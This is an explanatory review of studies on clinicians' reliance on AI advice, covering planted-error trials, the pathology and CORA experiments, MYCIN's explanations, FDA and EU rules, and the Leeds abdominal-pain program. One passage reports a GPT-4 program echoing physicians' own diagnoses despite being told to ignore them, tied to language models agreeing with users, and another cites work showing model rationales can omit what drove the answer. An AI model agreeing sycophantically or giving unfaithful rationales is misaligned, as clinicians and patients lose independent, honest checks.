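A smaller study in Sánchez's review does have an unaided comparison. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The investigators had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate, but this is unusually direct evidence of errors of omission, in which readers overlook cancers because the AI did not mark them.

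### Physicians trained to use a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2026) used this design with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

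The investigators randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

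| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference (points) | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the simple subtractions. Press accounts can confuse the two. The Italian news agency LaPresse describes the fall from 84.9 to 73.3 per cent as 14 points, which is the adjusted difference, but subtraction gives 11.6. The preprint's 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

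Averaging over all six cases probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the physicians with altered advice did as well as the others on the three untouched cases, they averaged 61.7 per cent on the three altered ones, a raw fall of 23 points. But a physician who noticed one error may have started to doubt the correct recommendations too, and some of the loss would then have occurred on the untouched cases.

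The control group received correct advice, so the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done alone. An American study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, avoided this problem. Clinicians in 13 states first judged two cases of acute respiratory failure without help and then judged others, some of them with a model's predictions. They were right 73.0 per cent of the time without help. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Harm from the biased model therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the 14-point gap between the two. The proportion in Pakistan could be different, but wrong advice probably did some harm there too.

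The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course was useful because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done better, worse or the same. The result does show that a course of this kind is not enough. The same group has since run a trial of behavioural nudges as a remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

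### Would a colleague have misled them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians in the same way. If so, the trial may have measured how physicians respond to advice whatever its source. Sánchez cites some evidence for this from an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether investigators attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

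Qazi and colleagues had no group that received the same errors from a person, so their study does not show that physicians have a special weakness for machines. It does show that physicians with wrong recommendations diagnosed less accurately. A program's errors can also spread further than a colleague's usually do. A mistaken colleague advises a few doctors, who can ask for the reasoning and may know the colleague's weak areas, such as kidney disease. A program used at 50 hospitals can repeat one mistake at all of them, and a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may get the same program's answer again.

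The name "automation bias" can also mislead, because following the advice may be what the evidence warrants. Suppose a physician is right in 80 per cent of cases and a program in 95 per cent, that each case has two possible diagnoses, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), and the program will be right in 83 per cent of those disagreements. A physician with no other way to tell who is right should follow the program, and will then be misled every time it is wrong. So following wrong advice is not by itself proof of bias. An experiment shows bias only if clinicians have a reason to doubt the advice and neglect it. Qazi and colleagues partly met this condition by using errors that trained doctors were supposed to be able to spot.

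### When the patients' outcomes contradict the computer

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a more explicit reason for doubt. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform, excluded 18 who failed attention checks, and analysed the answers of 223, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

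The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

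| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

If the patients in the first experiment had been real, the false label would have prevented some of them from recovering. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover on average, compared with 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. If every patient received the drug, 21 would recover in each group.

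The physicians' own decisions also limited what they could learn. In the second experiment they left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, a small sample for noticing that people recovered just as often without the drug. But they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. That should have been a strong hint, yet they rated the drug at 47 for this group.

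Many physicians may have misunderstood what the rating was meant to measure. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are very close to the 70 per cent of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Physicians who rated the drug by that figure alone, without subtracting recoveries among the untreated, would have given similar ratings. This would explain why they believed a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it about 20 points lower for patients with a different label.

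Sixty patients may not have given physicians a strong reason to stop trusting the label. The typical physician in the first experiment could compare 27 treated patients in one group with 17 in the other. With numbers this small, the two recovery rates will often differ by 15 points by chance. A physician who assumed that somebody had tested the AI could reasonably have given the label some weight until the end. Vinas and colleagues told participants nothing about testing, but think they probably assumed it had been done. They also showed the label before the physician decided, which encourages deference, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

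Neither experiment had a group without labels, so the second cannot show how much the AI contributed to belief in the useless drug. In earlier experiments with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern without attributing the labels to an AI, which fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument.

Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians in the first experiment to rate how reliable they thought the AI was, and the average was 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug, which is another reason not to treat a survey of trust as a measure of reliance.

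### The same signal under two names

Physicians in these experiments gave the computer too much weight, but physicians can also give it too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, to judge written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection and chose a treatment, saw a diagnostic signal, and then answered again. The signal was an AI prediction for some physicians, chosen at random, and for the others it was the result of a dipstick, a chemical strip that doctors routinely dip in urine. The signal was equally accurate under both names.

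Physicians changed their estimates 41 per cent less when a signal came from AI than when it came from a dipstick test. For example, if a positive dipstick result raised a physician's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, the same result from the AI would raise it only to about 62. Roughly a third of physicians largely ignored the AI. This group could account for most of the difference, because the average response would have been a third smaller if they had ignored the AI completely and everyone else had treated it like a dipstick.

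Huang and colleagues interpret the result as scepticism about AI. The two signals deserved equal weight, so physicians gave at least one of them the wrong weight, but the comparison alone does not show which. They may have trusted the dipstick too much. The physicians who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing were otherwise similar to their colleagues'.

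The physicians who did use the AI made other mistakes. They treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. If a test detects 90 per cent of infections but also flags 40 per cent of people without one, for example, a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by only 2.25, while a negative result divides them by six. When they saw the AI's result alongside another that added no new information, they also counted both, much as MYCIN's formula counts two findings from one contaminated specimen. In this experiment, these mistakes led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI than with the dipstick. A group of doctors can therefore be sceptical of a program on average and still treat more patients because of it.

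The label "AI" mattered here, although it made little difference when the alternative was a human expert. The most likely reason is that the Danish physicians compared AI with the dipstick, which they had used for years. Their familiarity with it may explain the gap more than any general feeling about computers does, in which case the gap would shrink as AI tools become familiar too.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

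Experience helped somewhat in the mammogram experiment. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists, compared with 60 among inexperienced ones. But the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Their advantage may have come from skill at reading mammograms rather than greater caution about computers, since a radiologist who can see that an image is benign has a reason to reject a wrong suggestion.

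*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a program that underlines signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged two cases with the program and two without it. When the program was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67 per cent of the time. Working back from the percentages gives only ten such decisions, four by trainees, all wrong, and six by trained clinicians, of which four were right. The trained clinicians were also right more often when the program was wrong than when it was right (67 against 56 per cent), which is hard to explain except as chance or a difference between the cases.

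Evidence that experience makes physicians more vulnerable is even weaker. LaPresse reports a letter to *NEJM AI* in which Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda write that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable in Qazi and colleagues' trial. They suggest that physicians mistake the machine's confident prose for competence. They may be right, but dividing 44 physicians by both experience and type of advice leaves about 11 in each group, so one or two unusual people could change the result. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments averaged 13 and 11 years in practice and made the same errors as the public, but the disease was invented, so they could not use what they had learned.

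Experience probably helps clinicians avoid being misled by wrong output when they can check it against an image they know how to read. There is too little evidence to say whether it also helps with written advice from a language model. Less experienced clinicians may also gain more from correct output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a program that reads slides of lung tissue. With the program's help, the accuracy of junior pathologists rose by 12.5 points and that of senior pathologists by 4.4. A hospital that kept the program from its juniors because they are easily misled would lose most of this benefit.

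### Harm per error and harm per case

Guo and colleagues' trial is also a useful check on the experiments with planted errors, because the program's errors were real. Eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without the program, with a four-week break between the two, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the program and 91.7 per cent with it. In 477 pairs the pathologist was wrong alone and right with the program, and in 32 the pathologist was right alone and wrong with it.

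The program was wrong in only 120 of the assisted readings. In 12 of these, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the program's wrong answer. The harm can look negligible or serious depending on what one divides the 12 by:

| Readings counted | Number | Share in which the pathologist adopted the error after being right alone |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings with a wrong output | 120 | 10% |
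| Readings with a wrong output where the pathologist had been right alone | 34 | 35% |

The first row is the best guide to the program's overall safety. The last is the best guide to the pathologists' behaviour, since only someone who starts with the right answer can abandon it. The middle row mixes the two, because in 86 of its 120 readings the pathologist had also been wrong alone, so the program had no correct answer to displace. The final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120 readings, but this is limited evidence of the program's influence, because in 81 of those 93 the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was already wrong.

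On the strictest count, then, the pathologists were not especially resistant. They lost the right answer in 12 of the 34 readings where they could have, or about a third. The breast-screening readers' median sensitivity on missed cancers fell by nearly half, from 71 to 39 per cent. The two measures differ, but the results are closer than a comparison of 0.2 per cent with the large falls in the planted-error experiments would suggest. The pathology trial's 120 readings come from just 15 cases, each read eight times, and with 34 readings the true share could easily be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. A pathologist who reads a difficult slide twice may also change the diagnosis without any help from a computer, so some of the 12 might have gone wrong anyway.

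The trial also allows a rough calculation of both kinds of appropriate reliance. In 797 readings, the program was right and the pathologist had been wrong alone. The pathologist ended with the right diagnosis in 473 of these, so relative AI reliance was 59 per cent. Relative self-reliance, the share of readings in which the pathologist kept a right diagnosis despite a wrong output, was 22 of 34, or 65 per cent. Under-reliance was by far the more common failure, with 324 readings in which the pathologist stayed wrong despite a correct output.

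The harm per case is the product of three quantities:

> harm per case = (share of outputs that are wrong) × (share of those where the clinician would have been right alone) × (share of *those* where the clinician is misled)

In the pathology trial this is 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.2 per cent. An experiment with planted errors can estimate the third quantity, but the experimenters set the first and strongly influence the second. Dratsch and colleagues made the advice wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases, and Qazi and colleagues in half. They were right to do so, because at an error rate of 2.3 per cent, six vignettes would usually contain no errors. But the average loss of accuracy in such an experiment does not predict the loss in a hospital.

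The pathology program tended to fail on slides that were also hard for people. Pathologists working alone were right on about 83 per cent of all readings but only 28 per cent of those where the program erred. When experimenters instead plant an error in an ordinary case, most clinicians would have been right on their own, so the error can do the most damage.

Suppose the pathology program's errors had been spread evenly over easy and hard cases, and pathologists had still abandoned a right answer 35 per cent of the time. Each wrong output would have reduced the number of correct diagnoses by about 0.29 on average (0.83 × 0.35), and each correct output would have increased it by about 0.09. The program would then have done more harm than good once it was wrong in a little under a quarter of cases. This is only a rough estimate, since pathologists who met that many errors would presumably trust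 the program less.

Some programs in real use have been at least that unreliable. The sepsis model in Sánchez's review missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. By contrast, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found positive results in 76 of 87 published studies that compared people working with and without AI. But they warn against treating such counts as an estimate of effectiveness, because the studies measured different things, often in controlled settings, and few followed patients' outcomes.

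A low error rate could also make each error more dangerous. The pathologists met a wrong output about once in 44 cases, which is often enough to remind them that the program can fail. Clinicians who have seen several hundred correct outputs in a row may stop checking, and the next error could then mislead more than 35 per cent of them. An experiment with six vignettes, or even 658 cases, is too short to test this.

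## Experiments on explanations, citations and the order of opinions

A clinician who sees only a program's conclusion has to accept or reject it whole. If the program also shows its reasons, the clinician may be able to find a mistake in them. Physicians already ranked explanation above every other demand in 1981. But an explanation can prevent errors only if it shows the reasons that produced the output, the mistake is visible in them, and the clinician looks for it. Experimenters have tested whether explanations help in practice. They have also tested the simpler safeguard of having clinicians form their own opinion before they see the computer's.

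### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN's explanations began as a way to find programming errors. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how Shortliffe added a RULE command, which displayed in LISP the rule behind the program's current question. The team then realized that translating the rule into English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randy Davis later joined the project, replaced RULE with a command called WHY and added a HOW command.

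While applying Rule 037, MYCIN may prompt the user for the organism's shape. If the user types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule, which shows that the shape is relevant because a gram-negative, aerobic rod probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displays the rule that uses the organism's family, and repeating the command leads up to the main goal of the consultation. HOW traces a conclusion back to the rules and answers that produced it.

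MYCIN's explanations showed the rules it had actually used, so a microbiologist could spot a false fact or a rule that did not suit the patient. Judging whether a rule was true was harder, because MYCIN did not store the reasons why a rule's conditions should lead to its conclusion. The program also processed each question in isolation and sometimes misinterpreted what the user was asking.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for building explanations into an expert system: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion is useful when a physician doubts good advice, but a less persuasive explanation would be safer when the advice is wrong.

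### Heat maps, rationales and citations

A neural network has no rules in English to display, so developers use other kinds of explanation. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A language model can write a rationale for its answer in ordinary prose, and it can also cite sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a library for relevant passages, gives them to the language model, and displays them beside its answer.

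| Explanation | What the clinician can check | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's rules | Whether the facts are right and the rule suits the patient | Whether the rule is true |
| Heat map | Whether the program used a relevant part of the image | How it interpreted that part |
| Written rationale | Whether the argument and its facts are sound | Whether this argument produced the answer |
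| Citation | Whether the passage supports the answer | Whether the passage is correct and applies to this patient |

A heat map might highlight the base of the left lung in the same colours whether the program has correctly recognised pneumonia there or mistaken fluid for pneumonia.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a language model's stated rationale can leave out the information that determined its answer. The rationale can still be useful, since a good argument for a diagnosis is good wherever it came from. But finding no fault in it is weaker evidence than finding no fault in MYCIN's rules, because the cause of a mistake may not appear in the text.

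### Reviewable reasons in law

American law gives companies an incentive to explain their programs' output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device oversight. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, one of which is that its makers intend it to let health professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professionals do not rely primarily on the software.

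The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets this condition. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the program needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however well its makers explain it.

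A program that reads only text and meets all four conditions can therefore reach clinicians without the FDA reviewing it as a device. The law effectively relies on clinicians to catch some errors a regulator might have caught. Asking for validation results is sensible, because nobody can work out a program's error rate from one good argument. However, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) points out, the FDA has eased its transparency requirements since the 2022 version of its guidance. A summary of the program's general approach is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. American policy may change again, since the FDA asked for comments in August 2026 on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

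Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providers must enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this explicit mention. The requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed it in July 2026, and the law firm Cobalt gives the new start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as 2 August 2028.

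Awareness alone may not do much, since wrong recommendations lowered the scores even of the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

### Early tests of explanations

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, observed seven primary care practitioners and a nurse practitioner as they used a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Some participants saw a fuller account of the facts behind each suggestion than others. The fuller account increased trust but also led people to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who saw less detail doubted the prototype and relied too much on their own judgement. The confidence level the prototype displayed made little difference.

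Eight people are too few to measure an effect, but the result illustrates a problem with fuller explanations. If they make clinicians more willing to accept every suggestion, clinicians will reject fewer correct suggestions but also accept more wrong ones. A fuller explanation is a safeguard only if it increases acceptance of correct suggestions more than acceptance of wrong ones.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a much stronger test of explanations in their randomised study of a deliberately biased model. Bokov and colleagues report in their review that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm the model did to clinicians' accuracy. The explanations had a good chance to help here, because a model that has learned an irrelevant pattern may highlight a part of the image that looks wrong to a clinician. Bokov and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which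 written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Citations seem more promising than a heat map because the clinician can read the source, though the mere presence of a source may also impress people. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, cite an experiment in which citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the experimenters chose them at random. Because the participants were not experts and stated trust is not the same as reliance, Chanda and colleagues studied what physicians do.

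### CORA: when a citation seems to support the answer

CORA is a retrieval-augmented program for dermatology. It searches guidelines and a textbook up to three times, stopping once it rates the evidence as sufficient. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

The 46 physicians in the experiment came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer alone, the physician saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The relevant sentences in the passages were highlighted, but the sources' names were hidden so that a guideline's reputation would not affect the ratings. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

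Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The two measures of appropriate reliance were almost equal overall, at about 64 per cent each, but they changed in opposite directions when the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's rating of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer |
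|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the three found a supporting passage, and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not. But in the few cases where a supporting passage was misleading, physicians usually followed it and abandoned a right answer.

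A source can easily seem to support an answer more than it does. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source may concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. For example, a source recommending doxycycline for rosacea would match a question about a pregnant woman with rosacea, but would not show that she should take the drug, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy.

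The fall in resistance from 92.0 to 34.8 per cent is based on only 25 and 23 decisions respectively. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 79 to 100 per cent and 17 to 53 per cent, so chance alone probably does not explain the fall, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the citations caused. Each physician decided what counted as support, so Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who was already unsure of an answer might be more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. The rating would then partly reflect the physician's doubt, and removing the citations would change less than the table suggests. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unknown whether the answers alone would have misled physicians more or less often.

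Some physicians may have changed their answers because they thought again, not because of CORA's advice. CORA was wrong in only 17 of the 23 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's original choice. A group that reconsidered its answers without help would have shown how common such changes are.

The same counts support relying on CORA *more*. Its answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), so a physician who copied every answer would have done better than the assisted average. As in the pathology trial, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA offered the right one, and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in only 17.

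CORA's accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the questions came from the 45 per cent of the collection for which the program classified the evidence it found as sufficient. Clinicians will also ask it about patients whose problems its library does not cover, and weak citations may be more common in those cases.

### Lay people and physicians

Explanations may be more dangerous for people with less knowledge to check them against. Xu and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, used a dermatology program that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia University, where Xu works, reports that the explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. If these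 are percentage points, the explained advice would help lay people on average only if the AI was right in more than about 62 per cent of cases.

Primary care physicians' accuracy remained steady even when the program gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This fits the results well, although the students and physicians also differed in age and in how much responsibility they were used to taking.

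The dermatology physicians who used CORA were less resistant to its influence. When CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52 to 34 per cent. In this respect they look more like Xu's lay people than his physicians.

One possible reason is that the physicians using CORA read passages from guidelines and a textbook, which they would normally be right to believe. Another is that a physician who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check the picture, while one answering an exam question about the best treatment for a rare disease has nothing comparable to check. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but both explanations suggest that medical training protects clinicians most when they can check the claim themselves.

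### Whose opinion comes first

Xu and colleagues also found that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with an explanation. Having clinicians answer first is an obvious remedy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician on a diagnosis.

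Seventy American physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 physicians saw a computer program's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and then entered their answers into the program. It returned its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, and the physicians could then revise their answers. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

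| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90 per cent for the AI alone appears to be the median. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

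Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output did not score higher than those who saw it first, even though seeing it first makes people more deferential. Both findings can hold because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors and their program usually did better than the physicians, so deferring to it helped on average.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician and a program disagree in 100 cases and one of them is always right. A clinician who answers first switches to the program's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where the program is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong. A clinician who sees the program's answer first adopts it in 75 per cent and 50 per cent of those cases respectively. If the program is right in 80 of the 100 cases, the clinician who answers first makes 62 correct diagnoses and the one who sees the program's answer first makes 70.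 If the program is right in only 40, the clinician who answers first does better, with 66 correct diagnoses against 60. The better order therefore depends on how often the program is right when the two disagree, which a hospital would have to measure for its own clinicians and patients.

Answering first is also useful because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before consulting the AI. In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. Almost all physicians in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses, although the second-opinion group's scores rose in only about a third of cases.

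The physician's answers influenced the program's second opinion, even though Everett and colleagues had told the program to ignore them in its own analysis. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the program's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A physician could therefore mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation. Everett and colleagues connect the overlap with the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A developer could avoid this influence by having the program analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers, and hiding the result until the physician has submitted them.

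One physician did catch a mistake by the program, which had described a patient as having a fever when the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the American threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician pointed this out, and the program agreed. People who argue for explanations expect this kind of correction. It was possible here because the program had stated a specific fact and the physician had the correct figure in front of them.

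### A warning light on the advice

Another remedy is to tell clinicians which recommendations to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also received two "nudges", small changes in presentation that leave people free to choose. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other showed a red, amber or green traffic light rating each recommendation's accuracy, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

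The physicians who received the nudges scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the physicians already had the training that had not been enough in the earlier trial. The effect could be small, though, and the separate effect of each nudge is unknown because the same physicians received both.

The traffic light is also computer advice. Physicians may have examined a recommendation more carefully when the light was red, or they may have simply obeyed the light. The average over six cases is consistent with both explanations. The difference would matter when the light was wrong, because a physician who had learned to obey it would be unlikely to catch a bad recommendation marked green.

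Such mistakes are probably more common in practice than in the trial. The investigators inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If each model misses 20 per cent of errors, all three will miss the same error in fewer than one case in 100 if their failures are unrelated, but could do so in as many as one in five if they have learned the same falsehood from similar text. Testing the lights on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself would show which figure is more accurate.

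### How jurors judge the order

The order of opinions can matter in court as well as in the clinic. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment, 282 people judged a radiologist who had used AI. About 75 per cent faulted the radiologist for reading the scan only once, after the AI had processed it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If the two groups were about the same size, this 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so participants probably did prefer an independent first reading.

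The jurors were assessing blame, so their verdicts are not evidence that reading a scan twice finds more disease. A second reading also takes time that the radiologist could spend on another patient. But the verdicts give radiologists who worry about being sued a reason to read the scan before seeing the program's answer, even when the program is accurate enough that seeing its answer first would lead to better decisions. This would protect them only partly, since more than half of the jurors still faulted the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

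## Field studies: what happens when systems are in daily use

Physicians in an experiment have set aside time to consider the computer's advice. On a ward, the terminal may be busy and the next patient waiting, and clinicians can ignore the program altogether. Field studies record what happens to patients under these conditions. They are hard to interpret because a hospital that installs a program usually changes other things at the same time. They are also scarce. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review, only four measured patients' outcomes in real care.

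### Acute abdominal pain in Leeds

In the early 1970s, a team in Leeds led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal built a program to help diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a form, and the program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses. One of these, "non-specific pain", covered patients in whom doctors found no cause that needed surgery.

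During 1971 the team tried the program on 304 emergency admissions, without showing its answers to the treating doctors at the time. The team entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had found at the first examination. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8 per cent of cases. The registrars, working from the same findings, were right in 77.0 per cent, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. Much of the difference came from appendicitis, which the senior doctors wrongly diagnosed in 27 patients with non-specific pain, compared with six for the program.

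The doctors also improved during the research. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks report that the proportion of diseased appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. This reversal strengthens the evidence that the project caused the improvement, since a general advance in surgery would not have reversed. But it does not show which part of the project helped. De Dombal and colleagues suggest that doctors benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer, both of which could help even a doctor who never followed the program's diagnosis.

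### How much of the gain came from the computer?

A much larger trial tested the program outside Leeds as well as in it. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British hospitals. They compared a baseline period with a later period in which doctors had the program:

| | Baseline | With the program |
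|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix perforated before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that.

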